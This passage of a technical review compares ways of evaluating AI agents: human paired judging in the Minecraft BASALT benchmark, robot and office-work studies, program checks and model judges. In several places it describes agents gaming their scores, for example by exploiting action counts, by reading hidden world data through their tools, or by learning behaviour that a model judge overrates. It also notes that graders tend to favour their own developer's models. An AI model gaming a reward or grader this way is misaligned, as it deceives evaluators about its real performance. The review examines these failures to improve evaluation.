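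A developer can also pay judges to compare an old and a new version of the same agent. The next table shows how much it would cost, on one task, to collect enough verdicts to tell similar agents apart. The costs are based on the earlier estimates of how many verdicts are needed, assuming that judges call draws as often as in 2022 and take 5.12 minutes per comparison.

| Chance that judges prefer the new version, if they pick a winner | Comparisons, including draws | Judging time | Cost at the 2022 price | Cost at $15 an hour |
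|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | About 50 | 4 hours | $230 | $60 |
| 60% | About 300 | 26 hours | $1,470 | $390 |
| 55% | About 1,240 | 106 hours | $6,050 | $1,590 |

The true costs could easily be higher, because two versions of one agent will often behave alike and produce more draws. Ten tests of a 60% improvement would cost about as much as judging the whole 2022 competition. A developer with a reward function can run the same ten tests overnight without paying anyone. Developers could save money by watching the videos themselves, but they would need to hide which version is which and would still spend 26 hours on each test.

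Large improvements take far fewer verdicts to detect. A developer whose agent has just learned to place water might need only a few dozen, or none, since the change would be obvious from a handful of videos. Human judging is therefore practical for checking a major change but a poor way to choose between similar settings.

### Reusing old comparisons

Milani and colleagues published the 2022 verdicts partly so that later researchers would not have to pay for them again. They call the stored comparisons a "fixed, preliminary leaderboard". To evaluate a new agent, a researcher adds it to the supplied judging website, where judges compare it only with recordings of the earlier agents.

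Ranking 18 agents from scratch, with 359 appearances each, would take about 3,230 comparisons and cost $15,700 at the 2022 price. Keeping the old verdicts and paying only for a new agent's comparisons reduces the cost by eight-ninths, to the $1,750 estimated earlier. A researcher still has to pay for those comparisons to get a place on the leaderboard, because the old verdicts do not rate the new agent.

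Reuse also assumes that new judges have much the same taste as those from 2022. If they care more about how a house looks, a new agent that builds attractive houses could get a higher rating than the original judges would have given it. A researcher could check by asking the new judges to repeat some of the old comparisons. Repeating a hundred would cost about $490 and would also help show how much judges agree, but so few comparisons would reveal only a large change in taste.

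The stored opponents will become less useful as agents improve. An agent halfway between GoUp and the weaker human player would have no close opponents on the leaderboard. It would easily win most of its matches against the other programs, and easy wins add little information. Researchers would then have to spend more on matches against GoUp and the two human players, or add recordings of other strong agents.

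Milani and colleagues warn that developers may overfit to this small set of tasks, which would give a false impression of progress. The fixed set of opponents adds to this risk, because developers can watch all the old videos and work out how to beat them. A team that uses the leaderboard for its final evaluation should ideally add some new worlds, though it would then have to record the old agents again in those worlds.

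Judges could also compare the stored recordings of GoUp's and Mirror's waterfalls. This would cost $230 if judges strongly preferred one agent and about $1,470 if their preference was moderate.

### Getting more from each verdict

The organisers already chose informative pairs in 2022, so the $14,849 already reflects any money this saved. These pairs were closely matched, which probably led to more draws and reduced the benefit.

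Milani and colleagues suggest that judging more than two agents at once may be more cost-effective. A judge who ranks three videos gives the organisers results for three pairings instead of one, though the three results are not independent. The judge also has to watch 50% more video and remember what happened in each. This could work well for three-minute cave searches, but three twelve-minute house builds would be hard to follow.

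Developers can use ObtainDiamondShovel, the practice task with a reward function, to check whether their software runs and whether a training method can learn anything at all, without paying a judge. The task probably brought more newcomers into the 2022 contest, but there is no sign that it helped teams build better agents for the main tasks.

This is not surprising, because a change that helps an agent find diamonds may not help it make waterfalls. Developers can get a more relevant signal by counting the agent's actions during the task itself. In the BEDD demonstrations, people pressed the right mouse button about 180 times while building a house, mostly to place blocks. An agent that presses it only five times has almost certainly not built a house. One that presses it 180 times may still have scattered blocks across the village, and Milani and colleagues warn against training agents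 to match such counts because they are easy to exploit. Developers can save money by using the counts to rule out poor versions before sending any to judges, but they still need people to choose among the rest, unless a model judge can predict people's verdicts.

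## Human-judged tests of agents outside Minecraft

BASALT's judges watch two recordings and say which agent did better. They don't interact with the agents or choose the tasks, and they never find out whether their verdicts were right. Researchers have made different choices when testing agents in other games, in a simulated house, on real robots and in office work. Some also measured how often judges make mistakes or disagree, which BASALT's organisers did not report.

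### Looking human and doing the task well

In the Navigation Turing Test, people watch two characters move through a video game and say which one a person is more likely to be controlling. In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) used a commercial game in which the player must run to one of 16 places on a large map. They trained two agents by reinforcement learning, mainly with a reward for getting closer to the target. The "symbolic" agent received numbers, such as its position and the direction of the target. The "hybrid" agent also received a coarse image showing how far away things were. Both learned to reach the target reliably, so the judges could not identify the person just by seeing which character arrived.

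Devlin and colleagues also removed clues unrelated to navigation. The human players had to stop their recordings by hand, so they stood still for a moment at the end. The team cut the last one to three seconds of these videos so that judges couldn't learn to look for the pause.

The judges were 60 employees recruited through internal mailing lists, in two studies of 30. Each judge watched ten side-by-side pairs of videos, explained each choice and said how certain they were. Six pairs compared a person with an agent, and four compared the two agents. Everyone in a study saw the same ten pairs, in random order.

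| Study | Agent compared with people | Judges correctly picked the person | Judges picked the hybrid agent over the symbolic one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hybrid | 84% | 78% |
| 2 | Symbolic | 77% | 62% |

Individual judges were wrong about a fifth of the time, but the majority picked the person in all 12 pairs. If judges err independently and each is right 77% of the time, the majority of a panel of three would be right about 87% of the time, and the majority of a panel of 30 almost always.

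The judges were less consistent when they compared the two agents. The share who found the hybrid agent more human-like differed by a statistically significant 16 percentage points between the studies. Devlin and colleagues suspect that judges' opinions depend on what else they have just watched. The choice of videos could also explain part of the gap, because each study had only four pairs comparing the two agents, although the team matched the videos' characteristics. If context matters, a BASALT judge who has just watched a human expert might be harsher on the next two agents.

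The study does not report how often two judges agreed, but its figures allow a rough estimate. If two judges are each independently right 84% of the time, they will agree on 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73%, of the pairs. The same calculation gives 65% for the human-agent pairs in the second study. For pairs of agents, it gives 66% in the first study and 53% in the second, close to the 50% expected by chance. Actual agreement could be higher if some pairs were much easier to judge than others.

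The researchers had hoped to replace the judges with software. They trained six kinds of classifier to distinguish people from agents, and the best were right 85% of the time on new recordings. But none was good at predicting which of the two agents people would find more human-like, which is the kind of prediction a developer needs when trying to make an agent slightly more human-like.

Later studies produced agents that were harder to tell from people. In *Navigates Like Me* (Milani, Juliani and colleagues, 2023), online judges could not reliably distinguish a new agent from a person, although they could spot the baseline agents. Such a result depends on the size of the study, since an agent that passes with a few hundred judgements might fail with several thousand.

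*Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) reports a test in which judges watched pairs of videos and chose the more human-like one. Both videos in a pair could show trained agents. Judges chose recordings of people in 74% of the comparisons that included them, and recordings of the best agent in 71%. An agent trained by behavioural cloning, which copies people's actions, scored 43%. The ranking was almost the same in a separate Turing test, which the researchers take as a sign that judges are consistent. This shows that the average verdict was stable, but individual judges may still have changed their minds.

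Looking human and doing a task well are separate criteria, and an agent can meet either one without the other. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a Turing test discourages a machine from appearing "inhumanly smart". An agent that always took the perfect route might therefore lose to one that hesitated at corners. BASALT's organisers kept the two criteria apart in 2021 by awarding a separate prize for human-like behaviour.

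Tests of human-likeness are still useful for studying judges, because the researchers know whether a human or an agent was playing and can check each answer. They can't do this when judges choose the more beautiful of two waterfalls, because there is no recorded correct answer.

### Live interaction and recorded situations

The most direct way to test an agent meant to work with people is to have people work with it. DeepMind did this in the Playhouse, a simulated set of rooms with furniture and toys. One player gives instructions or asks questions, and the other carries them out or answers. When the second player is an agent, the person instructing it can also judge how well it did.

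Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, explain why DeepMind wanted an alternative to testing agents in sessions with people. Testing an agent took about 2,200 five-minute sessions on average, or roughly 180 hours of a person's time. Scores varied between people and between sessions with the same person. People also gave slightly easier instructions to less capable agents, which made weak agents look better than they were.

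The team's alternative, the Standardised Test Suite, uses recordings of two people playing together:

1. Researchers choose situations from the recordings. The original suite had ten in each of 16 categories, such as lifting objects or answering yes-or-no questions.
2. The software replays the beginning of a recording, and the agent sees what the original player saw.
3. At a chosen moment, usually after an instruction, the agent takes over and continues on its own.
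4. The software records what happens and repeats this ten times for each situation, which gives 1,600 recordings per agent.
5. People watch the recordings and mark the moment at which the agent first succeeded or failed.

In one situation, agents were told to touch a particular candle with a pillow. One picked up the wrong candle and touched a cushion with it. A judge can mark this as a failure without ranking it against another agent's failure.

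This method took less than a sixth of the human time, or about 30 hours per agent. That is close to the judging time for adding an agent to BASALT with the usual number of comparisons. The DeepMind team could evaluate 5.5 times as many agents per month with 25% fewer judges.

The scores also matched the results of live sessions fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean that both methods ranked the agents identically). The correlation was 0.64 for hand-written tests with automatic scoring and 0.46 for a measure of how well the agent predicted people's actions. But the agents included deliberately weakened versions, such as one that could not see and one trained on a sixteenth of the data. Any reasonable test should rank those low, so the correlation among the best agents could be weaker.

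Watching a recording also leaves out part of what DeepMind wanted to test. The person who gave the instruction is no longer there to answer a question, take an object from the agent or correct a misunderstanding. The team's largest agent was too slow for live sessions, so nobody could check whether people would enjoy working with it. The method also requires software that can restore the exact state of the world at the moment the agent takes over. This is possible in a simulation, and probably in Minecraft, but not in a real kitchen.

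Under pass-or-fail marking, an agent can pass by guessing, a problem that paired verdicts mostly avoid. The agent that could not see did reasonably well at answering questions, probably because many had only a few possible answers, but it failed almost completely at following instructions.

### Measuring the judges' mistakes

Abramson and colleagues measured their judges' accuracy by randomly mixing reference episodes with known correct marks into the judges' work. The judges' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on true successes and on true failures, was close to 90%.

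To see what this does to the scores, suppose judges are right 90% of the time about both successes and failures. If an agent's true success rate is s, its measured rate will be

measured rate = 0.9·s + 0.1·(1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.8·s

If judges marked 10% of successes as failures and 10% of failures as successes, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time would score 58%, and one that succeeds 50% of the time would still score 50%. The mistakes would shrink the gap from ten points to eight but wouldn't change the order. Real mistakes can't be this even, because then no one would score above 90%, and expert human players scored close to 100%. Judges probably make most of their mistakes on unclear cases, so an agent that produces many of them could rank below a worse agent whose behaviour is easier to judge.

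The average human player scored only about 73%, so the team reviewed 100 human attempts that judges had marked as failures:

| What went wrong | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The player did not try | 25 |
| The player was clumsy or not paying attention | 19 |
| The player ran out of time | 13 |
| The player could not control the character | 2 |
| The judge was very strict | 15 |
| The attempt was ambiguous | 15 |
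| The judge marked a success as a failure | 11 |

The last three rows total 41, so the judging accounts for about two-fifths of the recorded failures. If the same shares hold for all failed human attempts, correcting the 11 plain mistakes would raise the human score by about three percentage points, and accepting all 41 attempts would raise it by about 11 points. These are upper limits because the team did not check for failures that judges had marked as successes.

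The choice between three points and 11 points depends on how strict a judge should be. Some judges failed a player for typing an unnecessary message or for building a row with plants lying on their sides. The instructions did not settle these cases, so more careful judges would not have solved the problem.

### Robots in seven laboratories

Showing different judges the same thing is much harder with real robots, because even laboratories with the same robot have different tables, lighting and objects. The usual solution is to standardise the test, but this limits it to a few tasks. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) instead lets each evaluator choose the task and standardises only the comparison between two policies.

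Evaluators at seven academic institutions used the same type of robot arm. When an evaluator was ready, a central server picked two of seven policies at random. The evaluator arranged some objects, wrote an instruction and ran both policies, putting everything back in nearly the same place between runs. The evaluator then scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100, chose the better one and explained why.

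The evaluators did not know which policies they were testing, because their software showed only network addresses. This precaution was important because they were robotics researchers who might have had favourites, and one of them, Karl Pertsch, had led the development of one of the policies. The blinding would have failed if evaluators could recognise a policy by how it moved, which the study did not test.

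In 11% of the 612 comparisons, the evaluator's preference did not match the progress scores. Sometimes both policies had the same score. In one case, both robots took an object out of a bowl, but the evaluator preferred the one that put it down next to the bowl because this was "the more natural thing to do". Other evaluators favored quick or decisive movements. The preferences therefore reflect style as well as success, even though nobody asked the evaluators which robot looked more human.

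Letting evaluators choose the tasks creates a problem for the rating system. If a task is so hard that both policies almost always fail, a verdict says little about which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore extended the Bradley–Terry model by sorting comparisons into groups of similar difficulty:

P(A beats B) = Σ ν(t) · σ[θ(A) + ψ(A,t) − τ(t)] · (1 − σ[θ(B) + ψ(B,t) − τ(t)])

The sum runs over the groups t. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. θ is a policy's overall skill, τ is the difficulty of the group, and ψ is how much better or worse than usual the policy is at that kind of task. The weight ν is the share of comparisons in the group, and the two factors after it are the chance that A succeeds and the chance that B fails.

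Suppose A has a skill of 1, B has a skill of 0 and neither has a speciality. On tasks with a difficulty of 0, A alone succeeds 37% of the time and B alone 13% of the time. At a difficulty of 5, these figures fall to 1.8% and 0.7%, so a verdict is much less likely to reflect a difference in success.

The model infers the groups from the verdicts alone. With the default of 60 groups, it estimates about 550 numbers from 612 verdicts, though a penalty keeps many of those numbers small. BASALT's ratings have no equivalent adjustment for a difficult world.

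To test the method, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task. The team averaged the progress scores from the resulting 4,284 runs to produce what it calls an "oracle" ranking. The paired verdicts reproduced this ranking better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy. About 100 comparisons, or 200 runs, were enough for a good match.

However, the oracle is not an independent check on the judges, because the same evaluators supplied both the progress scores and the preferences on the same tasks. A bias they shared would affect both. The conventional test used different tasks, which put it at a disadvantage. The result is good evidence that a modest number of comparisons can replace running every policy on every task, but it does not show that the evaluators' opinions were right.

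Two later publications describe further limits. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the rankings depend on who takes part and which tasks they choose, and that preferences do not give the success rates a company would need before using a robot. *RoboColosseum* (2026), which introduces a newer evaluation system, points out that RoboArena used only one type of robot and makes it difficult to change one factor at a time. RoboColosseum also uses paired comparisons in one of its tracks and directs costly robot trials towards pairs of models whose relative ranking is uncertain.

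Atreya and colleagues do not report how often evaluators agree, which would be hard to measure in their design because different evaluators normally see different scenes. Recorded videos avoid this problem because several people can judge the same ones. In *R2S-Eval* (2026), three people independently compared 200 pairs of robot videos from each of two simulated settings, without knowing which policies they were watching. All three agreed on 78.5% of the pairs in one setting and 80% in the other.

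The three judges had only two possible answers, so at least two of them always agreed. Two judges picked at random would have agreed on about 86% of the pairs. This is high, but the judges had a list of criteria, such as smooth movement and completing the task, and could not call a draw. Also, only one robot had succeeded in a third of the pairs.

*RobotArena ∞* (2025) likewise uses pairs of videos from simulated robots. The paper found that judges were more accurate when they had to explain their verdicts in writing, which supports BASALT's decision to ask for written reasons.

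### Professionals comparing finished work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses judges with far more relevant experience. Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, wrote tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a report, a spreadsheet or a design. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and the published results cover 220 of them. Each of these 220 took a professional nearly seven hours on average.

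The judges work in the same occupation as the task's author. They receive the request, any reference files and two or more anonymous pieces of work, usually including one by a human professional. They then rank the pieces and explain their rankings. They see only the finished work, so a model could take a dangerous shortcut and still win if the shortcut left no trace in the files.

Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The team collected three attempts by each model at each task, and three people graded each attempt. For 220 tasks, that is 1,980 comparisons per model, which may have taken about 2,000 hours of expert time, although ranking several pieces of work together would have saved some of it. All the judging for BASALT in 2022 took 273 hours.

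Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models tested in 2025, all of which have since been replaced by newer ones. Judges rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. They particularly liked its layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. A single win rate combines these qualities, so a buyer cannot use it to determine which model makes fewer mistakes.

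The blinding was also imperfect. The researchers removed model names from the file names but left the work unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. A judge with an opinion about AI could probably often guess which piece a person had written.

Patwardhan and colleagues give each grade a value of 1 if the judge preferred the model's work, 0 if the judge preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two judges is the average of

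1 − |H₁ − H₂|

where H₁ and H₂ are their grades for the same piece of work. Two judges who choose the same winner score 1, opposite choices score 0, and a win and a tie score 0.5. The average was 70.8%.

This agreement score is less impressive than it sounds, because the formula gives fairly high scores even to judges who choose at random. Two random judges who each prefer the human's work 60% of the time, prefer the model's 30% of the time and otherwise call a tie would score 55% on average. On that assumption, the experts got only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The team did not use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, because the grades are ordered, but weighted kappa can handle ordered grades.

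Agreement was highest for the weakest models, probably in part for the same reason. GPT-4o's work beat the professional's only 12.5% of the time, so a judge who always chose the professional's work without opening the files would usually have agreed with the others.

OpenAI also built an automatic grader from GPT-5. It agreed with the human experts 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points less than they agreed with each other. With the same assumption about chance, the grader's agreement was about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect, compared with a third for the experts. Agreement was lower on work by OpenAI's own stronger models, and Patwardhan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own answers. They excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not assess them reliably, for example when it needed internet access. They still recommend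 human experts.

*BRIDGE* (2026) went further in replacing the experts. It used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to grade GDPval work from 1 to 5 and counted a score of 4 or more as a success. The model never saw the professional's version, and the paper calls its grades "at best a proxy" for the experts' preferences. Its success rates are therefore not comparable with OpenAI's win rates.

A paired verdict doesn't show whether the losing work was still usable. In a follow-up check by OpenAI, new experts reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. They preferred GPT-5's version in about 23% of their ratings and considered it bad or catastrophic in about 29%. In the remaining ratings, nearly half of the total, they mostly described the work as usable but weaker than the professional's. An employer who only needed acceptable work would count many of these losses as successes.

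### Separating the judge from everything else

| Test | What judges see | Interact or watch | Verdict | Judges | Reported accuracy or agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation Turing Test | Two short game videos | Watch | Which is more likely to be a person | 60 employees | 84% and 77% correct |
| DeepMind's test suite | One recording of an agent continuing a situation | Watch | Success or failure | Paid annotators | Close to 90% accuracy on reference episodes |
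| RoboArena | Two robot runs in the same scene | Set the task and run the robot, then watch | Preference and progress scores | Robotics researchers | None |
| GDPval | Finished work and the original request | Read and compare | Ranking, with ties | Professionals in the same occupation | 70.8% agreement, with partial credit for ties |

These percentages measure different things, so they do not show that DeepMind's judges were better than OpenAI's. Deciding whether someone touched a candle is easier than choosing between two legal documents.

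DeepMind's test suite is the best of the four at isolating the judge as a source of error. Every judge sees the same recording, so differences between their verdicts can't come from the agent's luck or the judge's choice of instruction. The reference episodes have known answers, and the review of human failures separates bad play from bad judging. The suite's main weakness is that the "correct" marks still depend on DeepMind's idea of success, which matters most in ambiguous cases.

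The Navigation Turing Test has more objective answers, and all the judges in a study see the same videos, but they are identifying who was playing. Someone who is good at spotting human players may be poor at judging how well an agent built a house. In GDPval, several experts grade the same work, so differences between their grades must come from the experts, but there is no correct answer to show which expert was wrong. RoboArena is the weakest for comparing judges because the evaluator, task and scene usually all change together.

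BASALT could use DeepMind's method for its factual questions, such as whether a player harmed the village. If judges are right about 90% of the time, a hundred verdicts on videos with known answers would measure their accuracy to within about six percentage points.

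## Scoring by program or by AI model instead of by people

A program can answer some of BASALT's factual questions, such as whether two animals are in the pen when the episode ends. Several newer Minecraft benchmarks rely on program checks for the whole score. Others use a model judge, an AI system that grades the video. Both methods cost much less than paying people, but they can replace human judges only if they reach much the same verdicts.

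### Milestones in the state of the game

*EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang et al., 2026) tests how far language models can get through Minecraft's usual progression, from a first log to the portal that leads to the final area. Each run lasts one hour of game time (72,000 ticks). Every second, a scoring program checks the true state of the game against 22 milestones worth 10 to 300 points each. Most require the agent to hold an item, such as planks (20 points), an iron pickaxe (130) or a diamond (150). Others depend on where the agent is or what is near it, such as an active portal.

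The score is the value of the highest milestone reached, not the sum. An agent that found obsidian in a village chest would score 180 without ever holding a diamond, which players normally need to mine obsidian. This hardly affected the results, since only one of 600 runs counted as reaching the diamond stage without a diamond.

These checks accurately record what the agent obtained, but the score can misrepresent what the agent can do. Many language-model agents act through ready-made tools. When an agent calls such a tool to mine diamond ore, the tool looks up the nearest ore in the part of the world that the game has loaded and moves the agent there, even if the ore is buried in rock where the agent has never seen it.

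Yi and colleagues ran the same agents in the same worlds with two sets of tools. The unrestricted tools could read the loaded world, while the restricted tools could use only what the agent had seen or touched. Three mid-sized models got at least as far as the diamond in 76% to 94% of runs with the unrestricted tools and in 32% to 40% with the restricted ones. The strongest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, averaged 154 points with the restricted tools, while the three mid-sized models averaged 169 to 178 with the unrestricted ones. Someone comparing scores from two papers could easily pick the weaker model if the papers used different tools.

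Most of the advantage came from the tools' access to hidden blocks. When the tools could read these blocks but the model's own observations did not include them, one model recovered 70% of the gap and another recovered 98%. The task was still possible without hidden information. People using the restricted tools completed the diamond stage in 22 of 30 attempts, compared with 11 of 30 for DeepSeek v4.1 Flash.

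A person watching the video might notice an agent tunnelling straight to a buried diamond but could not be sure it wasn't luck. BASALT addresses this problem by banning reading the simulator's data, and any benchmark that uses program checks needs a similar rule for the agent's tools.

### Requests, success rates and human ratings

*MineNPC-Task*, by Mohan Doss, Xu and colleagues (2026), bases its tasks on what players ask for. Eight experienced players made 44 requests, such as "collect 20 oak logs", to an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers turned requests like these into templates that divide a task into subtasks, each with a condition for success. Software checks each condition by comparing the agent's inventory, equipment and position before and after, and by examining nearby blocks and creatures and recent chat. The agent failed 71 of 216 subtasks, or 33%.

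If a request leaves out a detail, the agent may ask one question before it starts. A player who asks for a pickaxe has to say whether it should be iron or diamond, and the answer determines what counts as success. This works when the player can state the missing detail in a word or two, but it would not help much with a "beautiful" waterfall, because players may not know what they want until they see it. An agent can also pass the checks without satisfying the player. The players liked the interaction and the interface, but had mixed views on how well the agent completed tasks.

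In *OpenHA*, Wang and colleagues report how often an agent finishes the task and how many steps it takes. They designed and verified the tasks by hand because they think lists written by language models cannot guarantee fair and stable success rates. Each agent attempted every task at least three times, in different worlds, and 30 selected tasks more than ten times each. Even when success is measured accurately on every task, the overall rate can depend heavily on which tasks the developers include. The agent TextVLA succeeded in 27% of its attempts at the selected combat tasks but only 10% across all combat tasks.

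*MineExplorer*, by Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), compares program checks with human ratings. The benchmark does not use a model judge for scoring. Its rules check whether the agent:

- holds enough of an item
- stands near a place and faces it
- enters a marked box
- leaves more or fewer than a set number of objects in a box

AI agents wrote the tasks and these rules. Human reviewers then kept 813 of the 1,039 tasks and rejected the rest for faulty rules, unsuitable scenes or other defects that the automatic review had missed.

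People also watched recordings of Claude Opus 4.6 and rated from 1 to 5 how well it completed each task. The average was close to 4 when the agent passed every check and below 3 when it failed every check. The averages differ in the right direction, but they can hide a lot of disagreement about individual recordings. With only one model, the comparison also can't show whether the rules would rank two models in the same order as people would. Some of the agreement may come from the earlier review, in which people watched the same model attempt the tasks and rejected those with bad rules.

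### What program checks could cover in BASALT

None of these benchmarks scores the four BASALT tasks, but their methods would cover parts of each one:

| Task | What a program could check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| FindCave | The agent ends the episode inside a cave that a person has marked in the test world, and did not dig down to it | Caves that nobody marked, and how sensibly the agent searched |
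| MakeWaterfall | The agent emptied its bucket, water falls from that spot, and the final view includes it | Whether the waterfall and the picture look good |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | At the end, a closed fence with a gate stands next to a house and holds two animals of one kind | Some harm to the village, such as careless digging that looks like landscaping |
| BuildVillageHouse | The agent built an enclosed structure with a door, from the same materials as the village | Style, location and appearance |

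FindCave is the easiest BASALT task to score by program because the test worlds are fixed. People could mark the caves in them once, and a program could then score an agent using only its position and a record of its digging. People would have to mark the caves in any new world first.

In EviCraft, a milestone counts even if the agent later loses the item. Under the same rule, the animal pen would pass even if two cows had entered and then left. A program would therefore have to check the pen at the end of the episode or for some time afterwards.

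In the house-building task, program checks would cover the least important part. GoUp's houses usually met Ryu and colleagues' written criteria, but the 2022 judges still rated people's houses higher. The checks would be useful mainly for rejecting agents that had built nothing.

### Models that grade the video

MineDojo, a Minecraft benchmark from 2022, came with a scorer called MineCLIP. It turns a video and a written description into two lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. A video of someone shearing a sheep should score higher for "shear a sheep" than for "build a house". The method is fast but better at recognising what is on screen than at following a sequence of events.

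Newer model judges can read instructions and explain their grades. *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) presents Minecraft Universe, a benchmark with 3,452 basic tasks. Before scoring a task, GPT-4o writes criteria for six qualities: progress on the task, control of actions, use of materials, efficiency, recognition of errors, and creativity. It then receives every 30th frame of the video, looks for evidence on each quality, and gives a grade of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. At 20 frames per second, that is one frame every 1.5 seconds. A twelve-minute video of house building would yield 480 frames, and a brief event, such as a single blow to a villager, could fall between two of them.

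To test the grades, Zheng and colleagues asked 20 expert players to work for an hour each. They had 500 recordings of people and agents attempting 60 tasks. A player who compared two recordings of the same task could choose A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The researchers kept only the pairs with a winner, which left 236. They predicted the winner from each automatic scorer and calculated an F1 score, which combines two shares:

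F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If A is the answer under test, precision is the share of the scorer's A verdicts that people agreed with, and recall is the share of people's A verdicts that the scorer also gave. F1 combines precision and recall, and is not quite the same as the percentage of pairs on which the scorer and people agree. If A and B each win half the pairs, choosing by coin toss gives an F1 of about 50%.

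These are the F1 scores for progress on the task:

| Scorer | Survive | Build | Craft | Mine | Explore | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineCLIP | 11% | 45% | 44% | 73% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MiniCPM (open model) | 65% | 43% | 80% | 59% | 53% | 60.0% |
| JARVIS-VLA (open model) | 73% | 62% | 73% | 84% | 65% | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 85% | 62% | 73% | 100% | 84.0% |

MineCLIP did worse overall than random guessing would on balanced pairs. GPT-4o did best on average but was weaker on crafting, where small details in a menu matter. With only 236 pairs across five categories, the scores of 0% and 100% could easily change in a larger sample.

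The MCU paper's headline figure of 91.5% is the average F1 over all six qualities, of which progress scores lowest, at 84%. The progress score is more relevant here because BASALT's judges decide which player did the task better overall.

The 100% for creativity is especially doubtful. In a separate test, GPT-4o's grades correlated with 227 individual ratings by people most weakly for creativity (0.63, where 1 is a perfect match). The players' own ratings of the same recordings also matched less well for creativity (0.69) than for progress (0.83). Since people themselves disagree about creativity, the perfect score probably means that few pairs had a clear winner and those pairs were easy.

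For progress, the correlation between GPT-4o and people was 0.78, close to the 0.83 between people. This is the study's best evidence for using a model as a judge, because it compares the model's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other, rather than to perfect agreement.

### Credit for agents without instructions

Milani and colleagues recommend checking human verdicts by looking at how an agent that acts at random does. MCU's results allow a similar check, because two of the four agents were versions of VPT, which takes no instructions. On the task of building a waterfall, these two averaged 0.20 and 0.25 for progress, while STEVE-1, which had a written instruction, averaged 0.05, and GROOT, which had watched a video of the task, averaged 0.15.

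The uninstructed agents might have emptied a water bucket by chance, in which case some credit is fair. The grading may also give credit for activity that has little to do with the task. Either way, a nonzero grade does not show that an agent was trying to follow the instruction.

Results from MCU-Turbo, a later version of the benchmark, give more reason for caution about automatic scoring. In its simple mode, JARVIS-VLA had the lowest progress score of four agents, 25.6%, compared with 29.1% for the uninstructed VPT. In OpenHA's evaluation, JARVIS-VLA was far ahead of VPT in all three groups of tasks. The two benchmarks use different tasks, and an agent can make progress without finishing, so the model judge may not be the reason for the difference. But a developer choosing between the two agents would pick a different one depending on which automatic score they used. Asking people to compare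 some of the MCU-Turbo videos would help show which score to trust.

### Easy pairs and missing draws

How often an automated judge agrees with people depends heavily on which pairs of recordings are in the test. The MCU sample mixed recordings of people and agents, and judges can usually choose easily between an expert and an agent stuck against a wall.

Suppose people compare 100 pairs of videos and call 37 of them draws, the same share as in BASALT 2022. Of the 63 pairs with a winner, 43 are easy and 20 are close. A model judge gets every easy pair right, guesses on the close ones, and never calls a draw. It would match people on 43 easy pairs and about 10 close ones:

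| Pairs in the test | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Only the close pairs with a winner | 10 of 20, or 50% |
| All pairs with a winner | 53 of 63, or 84% |
| All pairs, with half credit when people called a draw | 71.5 of 100, or about 72% |
| All pairs, with no credit when people called a draw | 53 of 100, or 53% |

The model behaves identically in all four rows. Despite the 84%, it would be useless to a developer who wants to know whether a small change helped, because that developer's videos would mostly form close pairs.

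Leaving out draws removes many of the pairs that people found hardest. It also hides a possible fault in the model, which may pick a winner where people see no difference. But giving the model no credit for any draw is harsh if the two agents differed slightly and the judge chose to ignore the difference. The most informative test would let the model call draws too, and report its results separately for easy pairs, close pairs and draws.

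BASALT's 3,049 published comparisons would suit a test of a model judge, because they include the draws and the videos. Milani and colleagues hoped that researchers would use them to develop automatic evaluation. Nobody appears to have published such a test, although a little-known one could exist.

The test would have to score matches involving a human expert or the random agent separately, since most of these are easy to judge. It could also compare how well the model answers direct questions, such as whether a player harmed the village, with how well it gives overall verdicts. If it did well on the direct questions and badly on the verdicts, developers could use it to check facts and leave judgments of taste to people. But the result would be hard to interpret without knowing how often two human judges agree on the same pair. A model that agrees with people 70% of the time is poor if people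 agree with each other 95% of the time, but about as good as a second human judge if they agree 72% of the time.

### Training against a model judge

MCU's software lets researchers use the model judge's grades as a reward for reinforcement learning. This would give BASALT-like tasks the reward they lack, but the agent would then learn to do whatever earns a high grade, including things the judge grades highly by mistake.

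Even choosing among finished agents has this effect. Suppose a judge's score is the sum of an agent's true quality and an independent error that varies equally. The correlation between score and quality would be about 0.71, similar to the 0.70 between GPT-4o and people for use of materials. If a developer has 1,000 versions of an agent and keeps the one with the highest score, its score will be about 4.6 points above average on a scale where true quality has a standard deviation of 1. About 2.3 of those points will come from higher quality and the other 2.3 from the judge's error.

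The errors in this example are random, and the developer still gets a better agent. Errors can do more harm in reinforcement learning, which keeps reinforcing any behaviour the judge overrates, such as building one wall and standing so close that it fills the frame. This is specification gaming again, except that the agent exploits a model's scores instead of a written formula.

Using GPT-4o for several jobs adds to the risk. In MCU it sets up the tasks, writes the criteria and gives the grades, so if it gets a rule of the game wrong, the same error could affect all three. OpenAI's automatic grader for office work also agreed less with experts when it graded work by the company's own stronger models. A GPT-4o judge might favour the agent in MineNPC-Task, which was built on GPT-4o, unlike the agents in MCU's experiments.

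Developers can reduce these problems by training against one judge and testing with another, preferably one that makes different mistakes. They can also have people review the highest-graded recordings, where overrated behaviour is most likely to appear.

### The final score

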